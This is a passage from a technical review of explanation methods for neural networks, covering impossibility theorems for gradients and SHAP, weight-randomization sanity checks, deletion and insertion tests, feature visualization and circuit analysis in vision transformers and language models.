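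Newer work tries to determine exactly how much a user must know before an explanation becomes informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) starts with the set of models that a user considers possible. Seeing the prediction for one input rules out some of them. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it then reduces the number of combinations of predictions that the remaining models can produce on a random sample of other inputs. This definition is easy to meet, since learning something about a tiny neighbourhood is enough.

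Common explanation methods are still uninformative when the set of possible models is rich. If the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient and the prediction together determine it completely. This no longer holds if the model can deviate even slightly from a straight line. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ never changes the output by more than 0.001, but it adds 1 to the slope at $x = 0$. The gradient could then be almost anything, and the user learns nothing from it about the model's behavior at other inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions, even when the slope is bounded. They become informative once the user also knows a bound on how fast the slope can change. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when the depth has a known limit.

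This fits with Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that the gradient is reliable within a small enough neighbourhood. The user can work out how small from a limit on the model's curvature, but a ReLU network has no such limit because its slope jumps from one value to another at kinks. Günther and colleagues prove that for the same rich classes any finite number of gradient or SHAP explanations is as uninformative as one, because a model can satisfy each of them by changing in an arbitrarily small region.

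Günther and colleagues still consider local explanations a helpful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, where a wrong lead does little harm, but object to them where people need conclusions they can rely on. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend feature visualization for generating hypotheses but not for confirming them. The theorems from Günther and colleagues apply to tabular data, and they leave images to future work. They do mention earlier observations that networks trained to resist small disturbances have gradients that people find easier to read, as one would expect if smoother models are easier to explain.

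A limit on curvature also rescues complete methods to some extent. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study methods that satisfy completeness, a version of linearity, and a rule that features with no effect get 0. For smooth models they show that

$$\Phi(x,f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \Phi(x, R)$$

where $x'$ is the baseline, $x_0$ is any chosen point, $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, and $R$ is the part of the model that a straight-line approximation at $x_0$ leaves out. If the model is nearly linear, $R$ is small and all such methods give nearly the same map: the gradient times the distance from the baseline.

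For a single feature with baseline 0 and $x = 1$, the attribution differs from the slope at $x$ by at most $M/2$, where $M$ is the largest curvature between 0 and 1. An attribution above $M/2$ therefore guarantees that the output is rising at $x$. The guarantee does not cover model $B$ because of its sharp bend at 0.5. Its gradient times distance is −1, its attribution is 1, and the bend causes the whole difference.

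The guarantee is of little use for photographs because Taimeskhanov and Garreau's general bound grows with the number of inputs, and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 of them. They suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks, but the closer the smoothed network is to the original, the larger its curvature and the weaker the bound.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude instead that the axioms are too restrictive. They keep only linearity and build attributions from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Because this drops completeness, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues no longer applies. The underlying difficulty remains in the simplest version of their construction, which scores a feature by averaging the model's output over all values of the other features. If a model ignores every feature but one, that feature's score equals the model's output,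 so at $x = 1$ the score is 1 for both $A$ and $B$.

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can discard a feature the model depends on. They construct a model on ring-shaped data whose output clearly depends on a feature with a SHAP value of exactly 0 at every data point. This can happen because SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, and its outputs there can cancel out the feature's real influence.

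Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before calculating SHAP values, so that the calculation covers all those combinations. They prove that the model does not need a feature whose SHAP value is 0 throughout this larger set, and that removing a feature with a small average there has little effect. SHAP values can therefore show whether a feature matters anywhere, even though a single value of 0 doesn't establish whether it matters for one input. The remedy would be awkward to apply to images, because shuffling each pixel separately across a collection of photographs produces something close to noise, and a guarantee about how a network behaves on noise would not meet a radiologist's needs.

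Models in service are routinely retrained, and when two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one. Caraker and colleagues prove that, in this situation, no ranking of features by overall importance can reflect each model correctly, stay the same after retraining, and rank every feature. For example, if one trained model relies more on income and another relies more on the ratio of debt to income, a single ranking that puts either feature first is wrong about one of the models. They checked the proof by computer using Lean. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable under retraining.

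The theorem concerns overall feature rankings, not heatmaps for single images. But neighbouring pixels also carry much the same information, so there is reason to expect heatmaps to be similarly unstable. A heatmap could then change after a routine model update even though the patient's scan and the diagnosis stayed the same, and each version could be faithful to the model that produced it. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties between features that the data cannot separate. This makes the ranking stable, but the ranking then describes the average of at least 25 models, and the hospital runs only one of them.

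## Measurements on trained networks

The impossibility theorems describe the worst case, but anyone running a particular network can test a visualization on it. Researchers scramble the network's weights to see whether a saliency map changes, remove the pixels the map highlights to see whether the output changes, and feed optimised images back into the network to see whether they activate the same units as real photographs. Failing any of these tests is strong evidence against a visualization, but passing is weaker evidence for it than many researchers assume.

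### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights in the last layer of a trained image classifier with random numbers and recomputed the heatmap. Then they randomized the layer below as well, and so on down to the first layer. They compared each new map with the original by eye and with measures such as rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

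Scrambling the network's upper layers changed the maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM but hardly changed those from guided backpropagation, which still showed the outline of the object. An edge detector, which has no information about classes, produces a similar outline. Someone who saw only the guided backpropagation map could have found it convincing even though the classifier no longer worked.

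The check is good at catching methods that ignore part of the network. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) examines heatmaps that show the dominant pattern in a layer's activations without using gradients. These maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the classifier head, the last part of the network, which turns activations into class scores. The calculation doesn't involve the head, so an image gets the same map for "cat" as for "dog".

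Passing the test establishes much less, because the map only has to change, and it can change from one wrong picture to another. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that uninformative maps, in which each pixel varies independently of the others, easily score well. They also explained why a faithful map might change only a little. Scrambling the weights from the top layer down leaves the lower layers intact at first, and a channel with large activations there will probably still contribute strongly to the output, even through random weights. A faithful map should then still highlight whatever that channel detects.

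Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 to how Adebayo and colleagues had compared the maps. They argued that Integrated Gradients maps from the trained and random networks scored as similar because the comparison ignored whether an attribution was positive or negative, and included pixels equal to the baseline, which get an attribution of 0 in any network. After they corrected both problems, the maps were uncorrelated. This answers the numerical criticism, but many displays also drop the sign, so a viewer may still see two similar pictures.

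Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of task can also produce the similarity. For example, if every image is a white digit on a black background, a map has little to highlight except the digit, whichever network it explains. Their experiments on simple custom tasks suggested that some of the original conclusions reflected the tasks more than the methods.

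Hedström, Weber and colleagues revised the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One version averages over noisy copies of the input, so that noise in a map has less effect on the measured change. Another scrambles the whole network once and, instead of comparing the maps directly, measures whether the map has become more complex. An increase would be expected if the original map reflected something orderly that the network had learned.

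Researchers still use the original version of the test and judge the result by eye, but they don't agree on what counts as a pass. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) scrambled the last stage and the head of their classifier, and the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform. They took the absence of edges as evidence that the maps had depended on learned weights. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) found that edges were the last features to disappear from their maps. They also counted this as a pass, because the early layers still contained learned edge detectors. Both interpretations are reasonable, but if either result counts as a pass, few maps can fail the test.

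Tests on networks with random weights have also raised doubts about the labels on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Researchers score a label by having a second language model use it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs get similar scores whether the underlying transformer is trained or has only random initial weights.

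One likely reason is that a random transformer still preserves information about which word it received. A feature can therefore respond to a single word, and a label naming that word will predict the feature's activations well. The label is accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything learned in training. Labels on trained models can still be correct, but a high score is no evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

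McCann adds that an accurate label may fail to pick out one feature. Experts labelled 722 features from two language models, but their notes contained only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, and it could score well for each of them because the scoring procedure tests one feature at a time. McCann proposes showing the second model pairs of texts, one that activates the feature and one that activates a similar feature, and asking it to use the label to tell the texts apart. If both features have the same label, the model can only guess. McCann has not yet tried this test, which would take about 32 times as much computation as an ordinary score with the suggested settings.

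### Removing and restoring pixels

Deletion and insertion tests change the input without changing the network. In the deletion test, the researcher replaces the pixels of an image a few at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the probability that the network assigns to the class. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones that matter to the network, the probability falls quickly. In the insertion test, the researcher starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map makes the probability rise quickly. Each test's score is the area under the probability curve, so a good map scores low on deletion and high on insertion. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised both tests in 2018.

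Zhang and McMillan write the two areas as averages over $k$ steps:

$$\text{Del}(M) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q}\phi\big(x \otimes u_q(M)\big), \qquad \text{Ins}(M) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q}\phi\big(x \otimes l_q(M)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the probability of the class, $u_q(M)$ is the fraction $q$ of pixels that the map $M$ ranks highest, $l_q(M)$ is the fraction it ranks lowest, and $\otimes$ replaces those pixels in the image $x$ with a reference such as grey or a blur. Replacing the lowest-ranked pixels gives the same image as starting from the reference and restoring the highest-ranked ones.

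The deletion and insertion tests measure different things. Suppose a photograph has four patches, showing a dog's ear, its tail, some grass and some sky. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if the ear or the tail is visible, and 0 otherwise. One map ranks the patches ear, tail, grass, sky. Deleting them in that order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.225. Another map ranks them ear, grass, sky, tail, which gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, an average of 0.675. The second map does worse on the deletion test because it ranks the tail last. Both maps score 0.675 on the insertion test, since the ear alone is enough for a probability of 0.9.

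Grad-CAM did well on both tests in Ahmed and Syfullah's study. They had trained a small network to recognise the 38 hand signs of the Bangla sign alphabet on a phone, and they wanted to know whether it looked at the hand or at the classroom behind it. Over 200 test images, with a blurred image as the reference, they got these scores:

| Order of pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
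|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

Grad-CAM++ is a later variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradient differently at each position. Its maps were sharper and stayed close to the fingers, where a person would look to tell the signs apart. Grad-CAM's maps spread over the whole hand and a little beyond it. When Ahmed and Syfullah kept only the parts of each image that Grad-CAM++ highlighted, the network's confidence fell by 97% on average, compared with 54% for Grad-CAM. They conclude that the network used the whole hand and needed evidence that the Grad-CAM++ maps left out.

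This is good evidence that the network relied on the hand, but random order is a weak baseline. Any method that outlined the hand would probably beat it, even without using the network. The randomization check makes it less likely that this method ignores the network. The test images also came from people whose other photographs were in the training data. When the researchers held out six of the 36 signers completely, accuracy fell from 96% to 85%, and maps that are faithful for familiar signers may not be faithful for new ones.

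The maps also would not have warned a user about mistakes. In all five misclassified images that Ahmed and Syfullah examined, the maps for the correct and incorrect signs fell on the same hand, which is where a user would expect them. The network's confidence would not have warned a user either, since it made 40 errors on the test set and gave the wrong sign an average probability of 0.81.

### How the replacement affects the score

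In deletion tests, as in occlusion, the output may fall because the altered image looks strange and not because the missing part mattered. Zhang and McMillan's results for Integrated Gradients seem to be an example. On ImageNet photographs with VGG16, a standard image classifier, the method's deletion score of 0.039 was the best in their comparison, but its insertion score of 0.098 was the worst. Grad-CAM scored 0.102 and 0.453. Integrated Gradients tends to highlight scattered pixels. Removing them damages the texture of the whole photograph, while restoring them gives the network only a few dots, which it can't classify.

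In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the replacement matters. They tested a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or without a lesion on 116 scans, and ran the deletion test with four ways of removing a patch. Three filled the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The black and white values lay outside the range of every test scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels unchanged and excludes the patch from the transformer's calculations.

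| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout tracks the transformer's attention weights through its layers and scales them by gradients. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradient over positions. With black patches, none of the methods did noticeably better than random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. With attention masking, the two best methods scored 0.336, compared with 0.512 for random order. The same maps from the same network can therefore look worthless or informative depending on how the test hides patches. Poolpol and colleagues think black patches disturb the network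 wherever they fall, which hides the differences between maps, and they recommend attention masking.

They also stress that the ranking of methods changes with the replacement. Gradient Attention Rollout comes first with black patches and Grad-CAM with white ones. But the two never differ by more than 0.01, well within the statistical uncertainty, so the study gives little reason to prefer either. It provides much stronger evidence that black patches can make a useful map look random.

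Grad-CAM explains a chosen class, while maps made from attention weights alone are the same for every class. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes. Its deletion score, where lower is better, rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to the score for a random order and worse than the 0.407 of a plain attention map. Much of Grad-CAM's lead may therefore come from being given a class to explain, although the averaged version also treated negative gradients differently. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the results may not carry over to a stronger one.

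Researchers have tried other ways to avoid strange inputs. Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting the highlighted pixels from the training images as well and retraining the network, so that it is used to the gaps. Poolpol and colleagues report that several attribution methods did little better than random in that test. But the retrained network is a different network and can learn to use whatever evidence is left. The test therefore measures how much information the deleted pixels carry, which may differ from what the original network used. A later method, ROAD, skips the retraining and fills the gaps with values that look more natural.

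### Good scores from a different computation

Deletion and insertion tests measure only the network's output, and a network can reach the same output in more than one way. To test whether this matters, Zhang and McMillan built a method that directly seeks a high insertion score. For each of several fractions of the image, it searches for the pixels that give the class the highest probability when the network is given only those pixels. It then averages the results to produce the final map.

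On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50 classifier, this method had an insertion score of 0.849 and Grad-CAM had 0.563, but this method's maps looked like noise. Zhang and McMillan compared the activations in the last feature layer before and after they altered the images, and found a mean squared difference of 1.494 for their method and 0.505 for Grad-CAM. The network still gave the class a high probability, but seemed to do so through different units.

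They then gave the method completely black images. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so a good method should return no map. This method returned one for 93% to 98% of the images, depending on the network. The map determines where the reference colour replaces the original pixels, so with a black image and a coloured reference, the search can create a pattern that was not in the image, which the method then returns as the explanation.

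The remedy was to stop the search from activating units that were inactive for the original image. This eliminated almost all of the maps for black images. On ResNet50, the restricted version still beat Grad-CAM on both tests, scoring 0.626 against 0.563 on insertion and 0.093 against 0.139 on deletion, where lower is better.

Zhang and McMillan conclude that deletion and insertion scores are not enough to establish faithfulness. Their experiment shows this only for insertion. The unrestricted method had the worst deletion score in the comparison, 0.207, so running both tests would have revealed a problem. Their own measure, activation similarity, can penalise a faithful map. If the network detects the grass behind a dog but does not use it to recognise the dog, a faithful map should leave the grass out. Hiding the grass would still change the activations and lower the map's score. They acknowledge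 that activation similarity is a proxy.

### Activations from optimised images and from photographs

Feature visualizations explain a unit instead of one input, so deletion tests do not apply to them. Geirhos and colleagues designed a different test. If an optimised image explains how a network recognises cats, the network should process it much as it processes photographs of cats. The test compares the activations that the two kinds of image cause in each layer.

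Geirhos and colleagues used the class units in the last layer of Inception-V1, because nobody has to guess what those units are for. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. For each layer they calculated the rank correlation between the activations from two images. They did this for photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), photographs of different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and photographs paired with a visualization of their own class ($r_{\text{vis}}$). They then put the results on a common scale:

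$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

A value of 1 means that a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza does. For example, if the three correlations are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.21, the similarity is 0.1.

The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. That rise is expected, because the optimisation forces the last layer to respond as it would to a cat. Other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They add that even a high similarity would not prove that the activations arose in the same way, so the test can only provide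 evidence against a visualization's faithfulness.

An optimised image for a cat unit could reasonably differ from photographs of cats. It may show only what the unit responds to, without the sofa or garden found in most cat photographs, and it may repeat the pattern several times. Its edges and colours will also differ from those of a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in such simple features, but they found that the mismatch continued into layers that earlier work had described as detecting parts of objects. In those layers, an image of a cat's features should resemble cat photographs more than photographs of pizza do. They tested only the output units of one network, with one visualization method. People mostly use feature visualization for hidden units, where no one knows the right class in advance and the test is harder to run.

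Geirhos and colleagues asked developers of new visualization methods to run this comparison. The two newer methods below produce far more readable pictures, but neither paper reports running the comparison.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image until its activations have a similar distribution to those of real images, instead of making the activation as large as possible. The real images are 50 photographs of a class, or the image patches that most activate a hidden unit, and the method compares the distributions in every channel of several layers. This discourages the repeated eyes and swirls of older visualizations, since few real photographs contain a pattern that many times.

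ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's pictures to the right class, compared with 29.4% of those from MACO, a leading earlier method. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, picked the right class for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. In a user study, 58 participants gave VITAL's pictures higher ratings and described them more accurately.

VITAL compared its pictures with photographs at the layer just before the output, where older visualizations had also come closest to photographs in Geirhos and colleagues' test. VITAL matches activations in earlier layers, but this doesn't guarantee that its pictures would pass the test there, because its loss ignores where in the image the activations occur. Suppose a channel has the activations 0, 5 and 2 at three positions in a photograph. A picture with 5, 0 and 2 at those positions matches it perfectly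 under this loss, but the rank correlation between the two is −1, the lowest possible.

Even a pass would be hard to interpret, because VITAL is designed to make pictures that resemble photographs. A picture may therefore show what photographs of the class have in common, including things the unit ignores. In an example from Görgün and colleagues, the standard picture for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, shows the whole mushroom. When they weighted the activations by their relevance to the class unit, the stem disappeared and mainly the cap remained. They acknowledge a trade-off between making a picture understandable to people and making it faithful to the model's reasoning. They used the weighting for hidden units but not for their main class pictures.

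Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the trade-off into a formula. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the activation of a feature. They look for the distribution $q$ that stays as close to $p$ as possible while its average activation reaches a chosen level $m$. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

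$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where a higher $m$ requires a higher $\beta$. For example, suppose that one photograph in 100 activates the feature at 5 and the rest at 0. With $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the weight of the rare photographs by $e^5$, or about 148, and they make up 60% of the new distribution. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then produces examples from this distribution.

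Zhou and colleagues compared methods at roughly equal activation, which is a fair test of readability. For 100 random features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, they showed sets of pictures to four people and two AI models without naming the method. On average, the people rated the clarity of pictures from Zhou's method at 2.92 out of 4, and of those from MACO at 1.92. Zhou's method also scored better on two automatic measures of image quality. The researchers did not compare activations layer by layer.

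The diffusion model also makes it hard again to tell which parts of an image came from the unit and which came from the generator. Zhou and colleagues admit that a preference for natural images may hide evidence that matters to the network but does not look natural. If a feature responds to a faint, fine-grained texture that people overlook, a realistic picture of an animal may activate it and mislead the viewer.

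### Faithful images that nobody can read

Zhou and colleagues treat strong activation as one side of a trade-off, but Gathers, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) use it to define faithfulness in *IntActEval*. They run a visualization method for 250 steps, feed the image from each step back into the network and plot the activation. The score is the area under this curve, so a method scores well if it reaches a high activation quickly and stays there. They tested five methods on seven image classifiers they had trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

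The least regularised methods scored highest on all seven networks. Adding random noise at each step came first on five, and plain optimisation with no regulariser came first on the other two. Methods that smooth the image, or that shift and rotate it, scored lower, and combining both came last overall. The highest-scoring images also looked the noisiest. The paper states in one sentence that the smoother images are more faithful, but this contradicts its own rankings and conclusion.

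Gathers and colleagues infer that the networks use noise as a feature when they classify. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the score's definition nearly guarantees the result. Regularisation lowers activation somewhat to make the image more readable, so a score based only on activation will usually favour methods without it. The score also averages activation over the whole final convolutional layer, so it can't show whether an image is a good explanation of any single unit.

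Gathers and colleagues consider an image faithful if it activates the network as strongly as possible, while Geirhos and colleagues require it to activate the network in the way real photographs do. These definitions conflict, since an image of noise can satisfy the first and completely fail the second. The second seems more relevant to someone who wants to know how a network will treat users' photographs.

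Heavy regularisation can make a visualization activate its unit less, though. Görgün and colleagues compared visualizations of 90 hidden units with the 50 real images that most activated each unit. MACO pictures produced the higher activation in only about 26% of the comparisons, even though they are made to maximise activation. VITAL pictures did so in 56%. Readable pictures can therefore still activate a unit strongly, and the choice of regulariser matters as much as its strength.

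Gathers and colleagues instead suggest changing the network to get readable images. They recommend plain optimisation on networks trained to resist small, deliberate disturbances of the input. In their experiments, this training made the images look more like objects and had no significant effect on the activation score. But it can reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the images would explain what a company's users get only if the company deployed the retrained network. Gathers and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not ask anyone to interpret them, so they did not measure how much more people could learn from the clearer ones.

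## Intervention tests and models built to be explained

Deletion and insertion tests measure only the network's output, so researchers who want stronger evidence change the activations inside the network. They diagram the parts they think carry out a task, disable the rest, and check whether the network can still do the task. Other researchers build networks that use the explanation as a step in their calculations. These two approaches provide the best evidence that a picture can be faithful, but that evidence supports narrower claims than readers might infer from the pictures.

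### Circuits in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector of numbers for each patch. Attention heads move information between patches, and feed-forward blocks process each patch separately. Both read these vectors and add their outputs to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because every contribution is added, the network can be drawn as a graph. Each node is a head or a block, and each edge is what one node contributes to the input of a later one. A circuit is a subset of the edges that is enough to carry out a particular task.

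Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, look for the circuit behind a single class, such as "zebra". They pair each zebra photograph $x$ with a copy $\tilde x$ in which software has cut out the zebra and filled the hole with plausible background. They run the network on both and record what each node $u$ contributes, $r_u(x)$ and $r_u(\tilde x)$. To test a candidate circuit, they give each node $v$ the input

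$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x) \,\big]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Edges in the circuit carry values from the zebra photograph, and all other edges carry values from the copy without a zebra. This swap is known as activation patching. The search goes through the edges one at a time and drops an edge if swapping its value barely changes the class score.

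Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the network performs the task almost as well with only the circuit's edges as with all of its edges. They measure performance by accuracy, but chose the edges using a different quantity. On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges kept nearly all of the accuracy. The best of the faster methods, which estimate each edge's importance from gradients, needed about ten times as many edges.

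The replacement image determines which edges the diagram can show. Suppose the zebra score is the sum of contributions from three edges: 4 from one that carries stripes, 3 from one that carries savannah grass, and 0.1 from another. Painting out the zebra reduces the first and last contributions to 0 but leaves the grass at 3. Swapping the grass edge therefore changes nothing, and the search drops it. The finished diagram shows only the stripes, although the grass supplies 3 of the 7.1 points. Żukowska and colleagues intend this, because they want to see how the network recognises the object. But someone checking a classifier for spurious signals would be looking for the grass edge.

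The circuits also describe only the network's successes, because the search uses 128 photographs per class, all of which the network classified correctly. An operator usually wants an explanation for the mistakes. A class also does not have one definite circuit. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search with different photographs of the same class, the two circuits shared 60% to 80% of all the edges that appeared in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each would therefore have between 75 and 89 in common. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the network, which may have several overlapping ways of doing the same thing. That is plausible, but a viewer who sees one diagram would not know that another was equally good.

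The most convincing test used circuits to change what a model does. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, often names a word written across a photograph instead of the object in it. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for 13 such words and reduced the change that the writing causes in activations along the circuits' edges. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on photographs without writing fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. The findings are this small loss of accuracy and the fact that random circuits of the same size did not have the same effect. The size of the fall in success rate is not a finding, because they report results at the intervention strength that cut it by about 90%. In the test with writing around the border of the image, accuracy on photographs without writing fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

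### Circuits made of features

A diagram of attention heads means little to most people. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, use SAE features as the nodes instead, so the viewer sees "graffiti" or "wheel". They estimate the importance of an edge from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

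where $m$ is the class score and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. The procedure picks the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before that matter most to those, and so on back to the first layer. It takes a few seconds per image. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the diagram shows features for green in the early layers, for roundness from layer 6 onward, and for Granny Smith apples in layer 9.

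To measure faithfulness, the researchers set every feature outside the circuit $C$ to its median and compare the class score with that of the full model $G$ and of an empty circuit:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}$$

If the full model gives a score of 10, the empty circuit 2 and the circuit 8, faithfulness is 75%. They also measured how much of the score disappears when they remove the circuit and keep everything else. Both measures depend only on the final output, so they added a third, which they call causality: they remove the circuit's features in one layer and record how far its features in later layers fall. The results for 1,500 images, with those for randomly chosen features in brackets, were:

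| Measure | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score kept by the circuit alone (faithfulness) | 94.1% (30.2%) | 85.1% (27.5%) | 82.3% (27.0%) |
| Score lost on removing the circuit | 99.6% (78.1%) | 99.8% (90.1%) | 99.7% (84.4%) |
| Fall in later features on removing earlier ones (causality) | 54.5% (35.6%) | 54.8% (33.9%) | 53.8% (31.1%) |

The faithfulness figures are high and far above chance. Removing random features also eliminates most of the score, so the middle row hardly distinguishes a good circuit from a bad one. The last row tests the arrows, and its result is much weaker, since nearly half of the later features' activation remained without the earlier features that supposedly produce it. All the figures are averages over circuits of many sizes, whereas the printed diagrams have three features per layer. A diagram small enough to read would probably score lower on faithfulness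 than the averages in the first row.

The diagrams omit a good deal by design. Kim and colleagues average each feature over all patches, which removes where in the image it was active. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks appear only indirectly, through the gradients. The SAEs also reconstruct the activations imperfectly, and the diagrams represent the missing part as an uninterpretable error node.

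Unlike the zebra circuits, these diagrams can include a spurious signal. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often contain graffiti, and the diagram for one such photograph had a graffiti feature feeding the freight car feature. Kim and colleagues removed features like this for seven classes with known spurious signals. The model became better at distinguishing images of the real object from images of the spurious signal alone. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Using one diagram per class worked nearly as well as a method that analyses all the training images of each class, which scored 0.917. But the researchers knew in advance which signals to look for, and a developer who did not might have overlooked the graffiti node.

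### Scores and labels that fail under intervention

Intervening on part of a network shows that the part matters to the output, but not what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use examples from neuroscience to make this point. Silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that depend on the silenced one. Neural networks can also compensate. When researchers remove an attention head, later parts sometimes make up for some of the loss in the same run, so a small effect does not prove that the head was unimportant. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a part is supposed to do and predicting which internal quantities should and should not change when researchers disturb it.

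Running a separate intervention for every feature takes a lot of compute, so a quick attribution score would be useful if it predicted the result. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They trained a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of 32,768 SAE features, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

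The correlation between a feature's SHAP score and the size of its measured effect was 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a probe with a hidden layer. The correlations with the direction of the effect were −0.054 and −0.157, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80 for the probe with a hidden layer. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

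The near-zero result for direction is less damaging to SHAP than it looks, because the researchers averaged the signed scores over many reviews. For a linear probe, the average score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ is the feature's mean activation in the 2,000 test reviews, and $\mu_j$ is its mean in 100 background reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so whether $\bar x_j$ is above or below $\mu_j$ is largely chance. A feature with a weight of 2 and means of 0.50 and 0.52 gets a score of −0.04, although more of the feature makes the probe's answer more positive. With a slightly different background mean of 0.48, the score would be +0.04. The weights themselves, which involve no such averaging, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effect. SHAP scores for individual reviews also did better on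 direction than the averages did, though still poorly.

Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately introduced another mismatch by using SHAP to explain the probe but intervening on GPT-2. Because the probe can rely on features that GPT-2 ignores, the experiment shows the risk of treating an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the language model, but can't show whether SHAP is faithful to the probe. It covers one small model and one task, so it doesn't show how large the problem is elsewhere.

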